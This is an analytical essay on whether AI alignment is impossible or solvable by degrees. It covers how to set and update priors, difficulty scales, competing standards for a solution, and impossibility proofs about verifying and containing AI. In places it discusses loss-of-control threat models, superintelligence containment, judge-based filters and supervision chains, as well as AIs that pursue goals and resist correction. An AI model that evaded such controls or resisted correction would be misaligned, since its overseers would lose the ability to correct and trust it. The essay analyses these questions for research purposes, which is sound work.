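# Is AI alignment unsolvable, or solvable to a degree? How to set the prior and update it on failed effort

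## Binary and graded answers to whether alignment can be solved

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what its developers and users intend, well enough to avoid serious harm. Researchers have techniques that work tolerably on present systems, but they disagree about whether those or any others will work on much more capable ones, meaning systems that can carry out a wider range of tasks and harder ones. Capability matters because people check an AI's work by looking at it, which gets harder as the system's abilities overtake theirs. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which sets out the AI company Anthropic's research strategy, compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's.

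People who estimate how hard alignment is often assign some probability, say 10%, to its being impossible to solve. Whether that makes sense depends on what counts as solving it, and on how the estimate should change as research continues without success.

### Priors, posteriors and point masses

A prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. For example, someone might imagine a hundred equally likely ways the world could be. In ten of them, no method of aligning very capable AI exists, so the person's prior that alignment can never be solved is 10%. In the other ninety, a method exists, and ten years of research would find it in half of those.

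Ten years without anyone finding the method rules out 45 of the worlds. Of the 55 that remain, 10 are hopeless, so the posterior for "never" is 10/55, or about 18%. The general formula is the same calculation with other numbers.

The ten hopeless worlds form a point mass, which is a lump of probability on a single value ("never"). The rest of the probability is spread over a range of dates (a method next year, in eight years, in sixty). If all hundred worlds instead had some date of success, however remote, ten years of failure would make the expected date later, but the probability of "never" would stay at zero. Someone with that prior could grow steadily more pessimistic about the next decade without ever concluding that alignment is impossible.

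In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, reports an update of this kind. Early in 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up a model's initial training on text prediction would alone produce catastrophic misalignment. After nearly two years of larger models without it, he lowered his estimate to 1–5%. In 2024 he had also given a 10–15% chance that reward-based training would bring out a misaligned character, and a 20–25% chance that long-horizon training would produce an agent with goals of its own. These are probabilities of particular ways alignment could go wrong, and even their sum would not be the probability that alignment is impossible.

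### Where "impossible" appears as a category

The best-known picture of the disagreement is a graph by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, who posted it on Twitter in 2023. Its horizontal axis marks five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP and impossible. The steam engine stands for a substantial engineering job and the Apollo moon programme for an enormous one. P vs NP is a mathematical problem that has been open since the early 1970s. It is roughly the question of whether a computer that can quickly check an answer can always quickly find one. The curves show how different camps spread their probability across these levels. Readers of the graph describe the "Anthropic" curve as having its main peak between the steam engine and Apollo and a second peak near "impossible".

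The second peak seems to reflect a separate suspicion that alignment might belong to another class of problem altogether, since someone who thought of difficulty as a single quantity that tails off would draw a curve that keeps falling after P vs NP. But the peak could also come from where the axis ends. The axis stops at "impossible", so any probability for "two centuries of work" has to go near that end, next to the probability for "never". The drawing doesn't show which explanation is right.

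People also disagree about what the axis measures. In the discussion under a January 2026 forum post, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, one reader took it as total effort and suggested relabelling it in person-hours, while noting that others take it as the kind of safety problem involved. If the axis measures effort, "impossible" is the limit where the hours become infinite. But this reading already fails at P vs NP, the mark just before "impossible". Mathematicians have spent far fewer working years on that problem than engineers spent on Apollo, and they lack an idea rather than hours, so the axis is no longer measuring effort at that point.

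The post itself argues that an easy problem can still go unsolved, which matters to anyone stating a credence. Its example is building a steam vehicle in 1765, where a mistake means death. The first such vehicle, built by Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot in 1769, had no brakes, because no earlier steam device had needed any. If developers get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), they might fail even if the task is only as hard as building a steam engine. One reader objected that a charitable reading of Olah's graph already counts this as part of the difficulty. Either way, the chance that people will fail differs from the chance that success is impossible. The post gives an off-the-cuff 10% for extinction through misalignment even if alignment is easy and the techniques carry over to superintelligence, so none of that 10% comes from alignment being impossible.

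Hubinger also places himself on Olah's axis. If the whole job were to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he would put it at the trivial or steam engine end. He thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible, is somewhat sceptical of P vs NP-level difficulty, and remains close to the "Anthropic" curve. Even a much more pessimistic reply under his essay gave a graded answer. Hubinger had called it a close contest between the values of one current model and those of a median human, if each could think longer and know more. According to the reply, the model had covered "Not more than one millionth" of the distance towards matching the human.

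*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) turned Olah's informal axis into a more exact scale. Each level corresponds to the technique that would suffice to align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society).

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special: systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
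| 3 | Human feedback plus AI-generated feedback for edge cases (Constitutional AI) |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI tools that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants help to improve |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a system's internal processes |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | Theory in advance, because experiments would be useless or unsafe |
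| 9 | A new paradigm to replace deep learning, the method behind today's systems |
| 10 | Nothing: aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle |

The scale is ordinal, so it doesn't measure the distances between levels, though Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. Martin defines alignment difficulty as the complexity and effort that success requires. The first nine levels describe what would suffice, but level 10 has no value under this definition because no effort would be enough. Martin also uses "impossible" in a weaker sense, since the darkest part of the table covers cases that are probably impossible in practice, if not in principle. A forecaster who says "10% impossible" could mean either sense, and the two call for quite different evidence.

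Level 10 would be difficult to tell from levels 8 and 9 by observation. The 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, lists the same signs for all three: capabilities jump suddenly, weak systems stop being useful models of strong ones, apparent progress is illusory, and developers get one chance. Seeing all of these would be grounds to move probability to the top of the scale, but how to divide it between "needs theory we lack" and "impossible" would still depend mostly on the prior.

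Anthropic's statement uses a coarser division, splitting the possible difficulty of building safe advanced AI, from very easy to impossible, into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable because it is "simply an empirical fact" that people cannot control, or dictate values to, a system broadly more capable than themselves. Anthropic concludes that in this case nobody should build such systems. For a "near-pessimistic" case, it suggests putting collective effort into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime.

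Anthropic expects that, in a pessimistic world, the failure of its safety techniques would be a key indicator that the problem is unsolvable. It also warns in the same document that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. That could make failure less useful as evidence, because the revealing failures might come too late to act on.

Level 10 is about *superintelligent* systems, and Anthropic's pessimistic scenario is about systems more capable than humans. Neither rules out aligning weaker systems, and Hubinger judged in late 2025 that most current language models were pretty well aligned. Both entries for "impossible" are therefore compatible with a graded answer, in which alignment works up to a certain level of capability and fails above it.

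### Three graded alternatives

Alignment may be solvable well enough, even if not perfectly. Engineers design a bridge for a stated load plus a margin, and bridge-building is not an unsolved problem just because a large enough load would break any bridge. On this view, perfect alignment may well be out of reach, but that would be no reason for despair. The remaining questions are what conditions alignment must withstand and how much safety margin to require.

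Alignment may instead be solvable only up to some level of capability, much as a submarine's hull holds down to a certain depth and collapses below it. A better hull can go deeper, but whether it is safe still depends on the depth. Martin sees the whole alignment problem in much this way, as keeping the available methods ahead of what the newest systems require. In 2023 he gave the example of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which plausibly needed techniques of level 2 or 3, about what developers were using at the time. He suggested that a successor might need level 5.

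Alignment may also be solvable with a remaining probability of failure. Commercial aviation has become very safe, but every flight still carries some chance of a crash. For AI, residual risk is the probability of a specified harm that remains after developers apply the best available methods. The risk floor, if one exists, is the level below which no further effort can reduce that risk. The comparison with aviation is imperfect because airlines survive a crash and investigators learn from it, whereas the worst AI failures might leave nobody able to learn from them.

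These alternatives are compatible, since someone could believe that alignment works well enough up to some level of capability, with some risk below that level. Just as a hull is more likely to fail under more pressure, an AI system may pose more risk as its capability grows, until the risk is no longer tolerable.

### All-or-nothing outcomes and a lump on "never"

The choice between a binary and a graded answer combines two questions. The first is whether the outcome is all-or-nothing, so that a method either works or might as well not exist. The second is whether the forecaster's prior assigns a positive probability to alignment never being solved. A binary model assumes both, so people can easily defend one assumption with arguments for the other.

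Whether an outcome is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree doesn't determine whether a prior should reserve some probability for success being impossible. A combination lock is either open or shut, yet a locksmith who has forgotten the combination spreads probability over the number of tries it will take and sees no reason to reserve any for "no combination opens this". A drug may relieve a patient's symptoms by a fifth or by a half, but a doctor can still assign some probability to "no effect whatever" because some patients lack the receptor on which the drug acts.

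If a nearly aligned superintelligence would be as disastrous as a wholly misaligned one, the outcome is close to all-or-nothing, but that is no reason to think a fully aligned one cannot exist. A valid impossibility proof could justify putting a lump of probability on "never" for the exact requirement it covers, but it would not show whether falling slightly short of that requirement would do any harm.

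Confusion also arises because a credence in "unsolvable" does not require a lump of probability. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that the risk floor lies above one in a thousand, 10% that it lies above one in a hundred, and 3% that it lies above one in ten. Asked whether alignment is unsolvable, this forecaster should answer 30%, 10% or 3%, depending on how much risk the questioner will accept. All three figures come from one smooth spread of probability. A pure lump on "no method reduces the risk at all" would give the same answer at all three thresholds.

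This suggests that we can test anyone who says "10% impossible" by loosening the requirement a hundredfold and asking again. If the answer drops, most of the 10% reflected how demanding the original standard was. If it stays at 10%, the speaker holds a point mass on impossibility and should give a reason for it.

This also determines the order in which a forecaster should work towards such a credence. The first step is to set the standard by specifying the systems, the harm, the probability, the cost and the deadline. The second is to check whether any impossibility proof applies to that standard. The forecaster can then choose the form of the prior, including whether to put a lump of probability on alignment never being solved, and compute how far a given amount of failed effort should move it. The record of what alignment research has and has not achieved comes last, because a forecaster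 who reads it first can too easily pick the prior that gives the answer they already had in mind.

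## Stating the standard that a solution must meet

"Alignment is unsolvable" has no probability as it stands, much as "the rope is too short" has none until someone says what the rope has to reach. A forecaster has to specify which systems a method must work on, which harm it must prevent, how improbable it must make that harm and over what period, and what it may cost and by when. With those four blanks, the claim that alignment is solvable takes this form:

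> By *this date* and at *this cost*, developers will have a method that, for *these systems*, keeps the probability of *this harm* below *this level* over *this period*.

Calling alignment unsolvable means denying a specific claim about what developers can achieve. For example, the claim might be that by 2035, developers will be able to keep the risk of losing control of AI systems that outperform human researchers below 1% over ten years, while adding no more than 20% to normal development costs. A forecaster could give that claim a 40% chance of being true, or 85% without the deadline and cost limit. Their credence in "unsolvable" would then be 60% or 15%, depending on the claim.

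Tightening any blank can raise the probability of "unsolvable" but never lower it, because a method that meets a strict standard also meets every looser one. Someone who gives 10% to "no method will ever get the risk below 5%" must give at least 10% to "no method will ever get it below 1%", and at least 10% to "no method will get it below 5% by 2035". "Never, at any price" is the loosest way to fill the last blank, so it should get the lowest probability of failure.

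The standard should specify the period as well as the level of risk. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century, so "a 1% risk" with no stated period could describe a fairly safe technology or one that will probably end in disaster. The standard should also specify whether it covers one developer's system or everybody's. If five developers each hold their risk to 1%, and the risks are independent, the world faces a total risk of nearly 5%.

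### What the main proposals require

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution as safe access to the main benefits of superintelligence. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* distinguishes two senses of aligning a system "well enough". Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a deliberately low bar in a long list of reasons to expect disaster on MIRI's website. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sets a very high bar in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety.

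| Proposal | Which systems | Which harm | What probability, over what period | What cost, by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Superintelligent agents, though not the most powerful possible | AIs that seek power against their makers' intentions end up dominating the planet | No figure | Cheap enough to prevent the harm despite the competition that actually exists |
| *Ten Levels*: works at any capability | All AI, however capable | The risks from unaligned AI | No figure | Not stated |
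| *Ten Levels*: lowers the overall risk | AI capable enough to reduce the danger from other AI | The risks from unaligned AI | No figure | Not stated |
| Yudkowsky | An AI able to stop others from building a dangerous one | More than a billion deaths | Below 50%, for one large task | At the first critical try, before rivals catch up |
| Russell | Superhuman AI | Loss of control | One in a hundred million a year | Not stated |

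Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment has four conditions. People must avoid losing control, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, build superintelligent agents, and be able to get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities safely. People have *avoided* the problem if nobody builds such agents, and *handled* it if they build them but can use them safely only for, say, mathematical research. In either case, people could still get the benefits by other means, such as large numbers of fast AIs that are only somewhat better than humans. So someone could be certain that alignment is unsolvable in Carlsmith's sense and still not expect a catastrophe.

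His account of the harm is also narrow. It excludes power that people voluntarily hand to AIs, and it excludes an AI that a doomsday cult builds to attack the world, because that AI does what its makers intended. Under this account, a dictator whose superintelligence obeys every order could count as having solved the alignment problem. Anyone who wants a credence that covers misuse has to fill the second blank differently.

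Carlsmith also rejects five stricter standards, any of which is easy to assume without noticing. *Safety at all scales* is the ability to move safely to the most powerful AI that could ever exist. He thinks people should leave that to the first safe superintelligences, because if those systems try their hardest and can't find a safe way to go further, people working alone would not have found one either. This argument works only if Carlsmith's safety range, meaning the most capable systems a developer can build and deploy safely, extends as far as the weakest superintelligence.

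*Fully competitive safety* means that a careful developer can keep up with the most reckless one, so the competitive disadvantage of being safe, often called the alignment tax, is close to zero. Carlsmith asks only that the tax be low enough to prevent a loss of control in the competition people actually face. *Permanent safety* would rule out loss of control forever, and *near-term safety* would do so for perhaps the first few decades after superintelligence. His definition includes neither, so one developer could solve the problem even if another's rogue AI were already loose.

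*Complete alignment* means that an AI fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. It would matter if a superintelligence were certain to pursue its goals without limit and resist all correction, because a small error in its values could then ruin the future. Carlsmith doesn't assume this. He thinks people can probably restrict what an AI can do and give it rule-like restraints such as not lying, and he sees no reason to give up on being able to shut it down.

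Carlsmith's definition has no number in the third blank because it describes an outcome, not how probable that outcome was beforehand. An earlier draft, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, breaks a safety goal into six components: the system's capabilities, the things it must not do, the work people can get out of it, how well the method competes with less careful ones, how confident people must be that all this holds, and how confident they must be that the method will work on stronger systems. For his own purposes, Carlsmith doesn't strictly require confidence, since what matters is whether the system is in fact safe. By that standard, a developer who gambles and gets lucky has solved the problem. To use the standard before the event, a forecaster must add a probability, and should also say whether the method has to be safe or whether people have to *know* that it is.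 Knowing is harder, so people could have a safe method without being able to establish that it is safe.

The component about useful work belongs in the cost blank. Without it, a method that makes an AI safe by making it useless would count as a solution. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is safe but doesn't stop someone else from building a dangerous AI.

*Ten Levels* addresses usefulness by distinguishing two senses of "well enough". The stricter sense requires a technique to keep working however intelligent the system becomes. The looser sense requires it to work on systems that then reduce the overall risk, for example by doing safety research, strengthening cyberdefence or exposing misbehaviour in other AIs. A technique that met the stricter standard would also meet the looser one, but not vice versa. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, takes the looser view.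 According to *Ten Levels*, he and his co-authors knew of no technique that would scale indefinitely, but thought it enough to align a system that could automate alignment research.

At level 10, the top of that scale, aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle. Even then, alignment could be solvable in the looser sense if weaker systems could make the world safe, perhaps by exposing the danger so clearly that governments stopped anyone from building anything stronger. How much this helps depends on how capable an AI must be to lower the overall risk, and people disagree about that as well.

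Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that carried out one large engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The task would have to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example, which he doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty, and that anyone who managed this could probably get it below 5% with only slightly more effort. If he is right, a forecaster should give almost the same answer for a 50% standard as for a 5% one, whereas someone who expects steady, partial progress should give two quite different answers.

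Russell wants proof that companies can cut the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, a figure he takes from the requirements for nuclear reactors. He complains that companies admit to risks of one in ten, one in five or even one in three. One in ten is ten million times his target, which fits his remark, reported in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer". But his target is annual, and he gives no period for the companies' figures. If one in ten is the risk over a century, the annual risk is about one in a thousand and the factor drops to roughly a hundred thousand, which is still enormous.

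This standard is high, but Russell doesn't claim that it is unreachable. In the same article he says that safe, aligned AI is possible but won't happen without regulation. He told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, which amounts to stating the standard separately for each harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

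An estimate can meet one of these standards and fall far short of another. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. That is well under Yudkowsky's 50% limit. But 5% spread evenly over a hundred years is still about 50,000 times Russell's annual limit, and extinction is only one way people could lose control.

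### Impossible in principle, or not in time

Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic writers on alignment, yet he considers none of the difficulties on his MIRI list impossible to overcome, given 100 years and unlimited retries. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a century in the future containing the simple ideas that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without that textbook, in his view, they have to succeed on the first try at a dangerous level of capability, because a failure would kill everyone who might have learned from it. They also have to do so before less careful developers can build the same thing. He guesses that within two years of one developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five more will have it.

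His pessimism is therefore about the last blank, the deadline. A forecaster who shares it might give 90% to "nobody will have a method in time" and only 2% to "no method exists". Reporting the 90% as a credence that alignment is impossible would badly misstate that view. The distinction also matters in practice, because a longer deadline helps only if a method exists.

The 2% would still need support, because unlimited retries help only if there is a solution to find. Yudkowsky supports his hopeful claim mainly with an analogy to neural networks. For decades, most of them used a complicated mathematical function that made them hard to train, until researchers popularised a very simple replacement that works much better. This shows that a simple fix can stay hidden for a long time, but not that alignment has one.

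Much of the recent optimism comes from expecting many tries at alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues that alignment is easier than people expect because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a sudden, decisive advantage over everyone else. Leike agrees that safeguards can develop alongside the models, but he told Transformer that researchers are still working on "easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". These disagreements are about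 deadlines, retries and spending, and someone could change their mind on all of them without changing their credence that a method exists.

"In principle" needs to be defined as carefully as "in time". In *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?* (2025), Remmelt Ellen, who argues that alignment is impossible, asks people who call it solvable to define every term. In his experience, they mostly make the claim in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy: humans are intelligent and can align with one another, language models already do much of what people want, or engineers have solved other problems that looked impossible. None of these analogies specifies a harm or a level of risk. Ellen defines AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) as a set of connected artificial components, so the first blank may have to cover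 much more than one program.

One reader answered that "solvable in principle" means that people solve alignment in some possible world, meaning any world consistent with the laws of logic. The reader accepted the odd consequence that alignment could be solvable in principle even if nobody alive today could solve it, for example if people would have solved it only had nobody assassinated Abraham Lincoln in 1865. Ellen asked whether "possible" should instead mean reachable from the present state of the world. For a forecaster it clearly should, because nobody can use a method that exists only in some other history.

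The best reply to Ellen is that people can work on alignment without asserting that it is solvable. They can give it a probability, and they can ask for the same precision from anyone who says that it is *unsolvable*. On the possible-worlds reading, that word would mean that success contradicts logic. Ellen also writes that if alignment is not solvable, the alignment community is not viable. That follows only if work that falls short of the standard is worthless. Research that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 5% would be extremely valuable even if nobody could ever reach 0.01%.

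### Alignment as a task without an end

Kaarel Hänni, in *alignment is infinite*, objects to the idea that alignment can be solved once and for all. He distinguishes the "big" alignment problem of making things go well for ever, as people and machines become better at thinking, from various "small" ones. A small problem might be to create something smarter than present-day humanity that is fine to create, or to end the current period of high risk from AI. Hänni considers both quite solvable. For the first, his example is humanity a year from now, which will be a little smarter than humanity today. For the second, people could come to understand the danger and ban AGI.

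Hänni's argument about the big problem starts from the premise that the variety of possible ways of thinking is unlimited. Handling a new one well usually requires studying it in particular, and people can seldom do that until it exists or is about to. A bright person in 1900 could hardly have identified the internet as something to prepare for, let alone understood it, and humans without language could hardly have prepared for language. So no protocol written at one time could deal adequately with everything that comes later. Hänni compares hoping for one grand method that meets all such challenges to hoping for one fixed procedure for doing all of mathematics and science. His standard is a remotely good outcome rather than proof of safety, and he thinks even that requires fresh work indefinitely.

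This conflicts with Yudkowsky's idea of a textbook, since Hänni thinks people would have to keep adding volumes forever. But he concedes that there probably is a text containing the source code of a mind somewhat smarter than people that would spend a century doing nothing except destroying any AGI people built, and would then destroy itself. Such a text would meet a standard that covered a hundred years.

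A task can also be endless without being hopeless. Doctors have eradicated smallpox, though medicine will never be finished. If the first challenge carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 2%. If every challenge carries a 1% risk, failure is almost certain eventually. Hänni's argument establishes that the work continues, but not which of these patterns the risk follows. He admits that AIs might go on doing alignment research indefinitely, meeting each challenge as it arises. He expects such a future to contain almost nothing meaningfully human. That is a serious objection, but it is about which harms the standard should count.

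### One prior under several standards

An example prior shows how much depends on the third blank. Suppose the systems are the first superintelligences, the harm is loss of control within ten years, and there is no deadline or limit on cost. A forecaster assigns a 20% probability to worlds where no method gets the risk below 50%, 50% to worlds where the lowest achievable risk is 5%, and 30% to worlds where it is 0.01%.

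| The risk must be no higher than | Probability that alignment is "unsolvable" |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 0.01% | 70% |
| One in ten million (Russell's annual limit over ten years) | 100% |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in the top row and the bottom one. If developers always use the best available method, the overall probability of losing control is between 12.5% and 22.5%, whichever row the forecaster quotes. The worst worlds contribute 10 points (20% × 50%), or 20 points if disaster is certain in them. The middle worlds add 2.5 points (50% × 5%), and the rest add almost nothing.

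### When the standard shifts in mid-argument

This prior gives a 70% probability that alignment is unsolvable at the 0.01% standard, but it doesn't follow that building superintelligence would probably end in disaster. Most of that 70% comes from worlds where the best method leaves a 5% risk. Averaged over all the worlds that fail the standard, the chance of disaster is between 18% and 32%. The claim that building superintelligence without a solution would probably end in disaster needs worlds where the risk is above 50%, and those make up only 20% of the prior.

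Optimists can make the same mistake in the other direction if they treat the 80% chance that alignment is solvable to the 5% standard as enough reason to go ahead. In most of the worlds where it is solvable to that standard, a 5% risk remains. If the harm were human extinction, that risk could still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces, as Transformer points out.

Absolute words in the premises are often the easiest sign to spot that an argument sets too high a standard. A comment under Carlsmith's essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum, argues that alignment is impossible partly because the solution "must be provably perfect", which Carlsmith had not asked for. "Guaranteed", "fully" and "for ever" deserve the same suspicion when the conclusion is about whether to expect a catastrophe this century.

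The systems under discussion can change too, typically when someone uses evidence about today's chatbots to support a conclusion about superintelligence. Hubinger avoids this in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* by calling most current models pretty well aligned and reserving "unsolved" for future systems. The harm can also grow, as when an argument starts with a model that sometimes breaks its instructions and ends with human extinction. Or the claim can get stronger, from "nobody has managed it" to "nobody will manage it in time" to "nobody can", with each version relying on the evidence for the one before.

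A forecaster who suspects a shift can fill in the form twice, once for the premise and once for the conclusion. For the LessWrong comment, the premise puts zero risk in the third blank. A conclusion that building advanced AI will probably be fatal would need 50% there, and the argument doesn't cover any level in between.

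## Checking what the impossibility proofs rule out

An impossibility proof rules out only the standard of alignment set in its premises. Before updating on one, a forecaster should work out what counts as success in the proof, which systems it covers, and what loosening each requirement would make possible.

In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three exactly equal parts. Relaxing any one of these conditions makes the task possible. The same tools can get as close to equal parts as a draughtsman or carpenter wants, and they can divide some angles, such as 90 degrees, exactly. If the ruler has two marks on it, they can divide any angle exactly.

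Most of the impossibility proofs about AI show only that no method can check every AI system. That is a much weaker claim than that nobody can check a particular system, just as the lack of a key that opens every lock doesn't mean your front door has no key.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Many of these proofs rely on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. The halting problem is to work out, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly, in finite time, for every program and input.

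To see why, suppose someone has written such a checker. They could then write another program, Contrary, which takes any program's text and uses the checker to predict whether that program would halt with its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the prediction is "halts" and halts if the prediction is "runs forever". With its own text as input, Contrary does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

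Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to any property of what programs *do* that some programs have and others lack. It covers "never outputs a missile launch code" but not "has fewer than a thousand lines", which is a property of the program's text.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Suppose the property is "sometimes prints a threat", and G is a program that has it. To find out whether some program M halts, build a new program that runs M silently and then behaves like G. The new program sometimes prints a threat if M halts, but prints nothing if M runs forever, because it never reaches G. A perfect threat-checker could therefore be used to decide whether any program halts, and Turing proved that no method can do this for all programs. If a program that prints nothing has the property, the same argument works on the property's opposite.

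Both theorems rule out a checker that is always right, always answers yes or no, and covers every program. A checker that can also answer "don't know" is easy to write. It can run the program for an hour, report "halts" if the program stops, and otherwise report "don't know". Better checkers report "don't know" less often, and neither theorem limits how rare that answer can become on the programs people care about.

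### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues released as a preprint in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021. They call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Their example program, HaltHarm, runs an arbitrary program T and then carries out an instruction that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts, so anyone who could always predict harm could solve the halting problem.

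This standard requires the guard to stop everything harmful and nothing harmless. If it were allowed to block some harmless programs, it could block every program that it can't prove safe within an hour. Nothing harmful would then get through, provided that its rules of proof are sound and its description of harm is right, but it would also block some useful work. The theorem implies that a guard this safe will block some harmless programs, but not that those programs are numerous or valuable.

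The step from programs in general to a superintelligence is also weak. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any other program, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. But a laptop can also run any program, and people can still establish what a particular program on it will do. HaltHarm is hard to predict because its author placed the harmful instruction directly after T. An AI that simulated T and then recorded the result would be harmless whether or not T halted.

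They anticipate part of this reply. Formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, already works for restricted programs such as train schedulers, but they think a superintelligence that takes the state of the world as its input would be far too complex to verify. This is a serious reason to doubt that verification will scale, but it is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem.

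They also concede that people confidently run billions of programs on connected devices with no formal guarantee of safety. They say computability theory cannot answer whether that practical safety would extend to a superintelligence. They claim a limit only on guaranteeing a "null catastrophic risk", which means filling the third blank of the standard with zero.

Their own illustration shows how little undecidability tells us about particular cases. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that leaves the most symbols on its tape before it halts, and no general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the question was still open for programs with only five states (a state is roughly a line of instructions), because nobody could prove that about 40 machines ran for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. The general problem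 is still undecidable, and six states may well be out of reach, but nobody could have worked out from the theorem how many states it would take for people to get stuck.

### Building only systems that people can check

A developer can choose an AI design that they know how to check, without having to check every possible AI. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for arbitrary models, and propose starting with parts that have a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Similarly, someone who starts with even numbers and only adds or multiplies them will always get even numbers, so they never need to check the results.

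Their simplest construction, which the 2024 preprint describes in detail, is a filter. A "judge" program checks each model output, and if it rejects one, the system substitutes a dummy output that the judge accepts. This works for any model that always produces its output in finite time. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of operations. A language model running in a loop as an agent may never stop, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

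A system that is guaranteed to halt can still be unsafe, since one that halts after a million steps can do harm on the tenth. Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes alignment *decidable* but doesn't make the system aligned or the checking practical. A model with 100-bit inputs has 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

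The filter avoids this exhaustive check, but it relies entirely on the judge, a program that the proof assumes can correctly identify every unacceptable output. Melo and colleagues call defining this program the main practical difficulty. For a superintelligence, whose outputs might have consequences people couldn't foresee, building such a judge would solve most of the alignment problem. So they answer the argument from undecidability, but building the judge remains about as hard as before.

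### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is a reply to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although in the worst case the search would be hopelessly long. Chess, for example, is finite, but it has roughly 10<sup>44</sup> positions, too many for anyone to search. But Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether a statement holds in *all* finite structures, so no algorithm can certify safety across every possible finite machine.

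A developer who deploys one machine doesn't need a certificate for all of them. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI that rewrites its own code keeps becoming a different machine. He therefore asks whether an algorithm could predict that a safe program will stay safe after its next update. He applies Rice's theorem to the property "the update leaves the program's safety status unchanged" and proves that no algorithm can do this for every program.

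His proof assumes that the update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A developer could instead use a rule that accepts a new version only with a proof that it is safe, and otherwise keeps the old version. This rule never makes a safe program unsafe, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The rule may block many useful updates, a drawback that the theorem doesn't measure.

Gumbau Mezquita goes further and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be given lasting certification. That doesn't follow. A program could print a list of prime numbers and update itself every day to add the next one. Each version would do something different, yet a short proof would show that all of them are harmless. We don't know whether anything similar is possible for a generally intelligent system. Gumbau Mezquita claims only that no algorithm can certify once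 and for all that self-modifying systems will stay safe, not that they are in fact unsafe.

He also argues that AI supervisors don't solve the problem. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks can miss things, and an equally capable one needs its own supervisor, so the chain never produces an unconditional certificate. But supervision can lower a risk without certifying anything. Company auditors, for example, catch some fraud even though not every auditor is audited.

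His main result for a fixed system is that no verifier can be infallible, complete (able to recognise every safe system) and fast all at once. Someone who wants safety would give up completeness. The verifier would then reject some safe systems, so the developer would have to find a design it could approve.

Another 2026 paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, uses Turing's theorem and Kurt Gödel's related theorem on unprovable truths to conclude that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The same caution applies here, because a programming language that can express unpredictable programs can also express very predictable ones.

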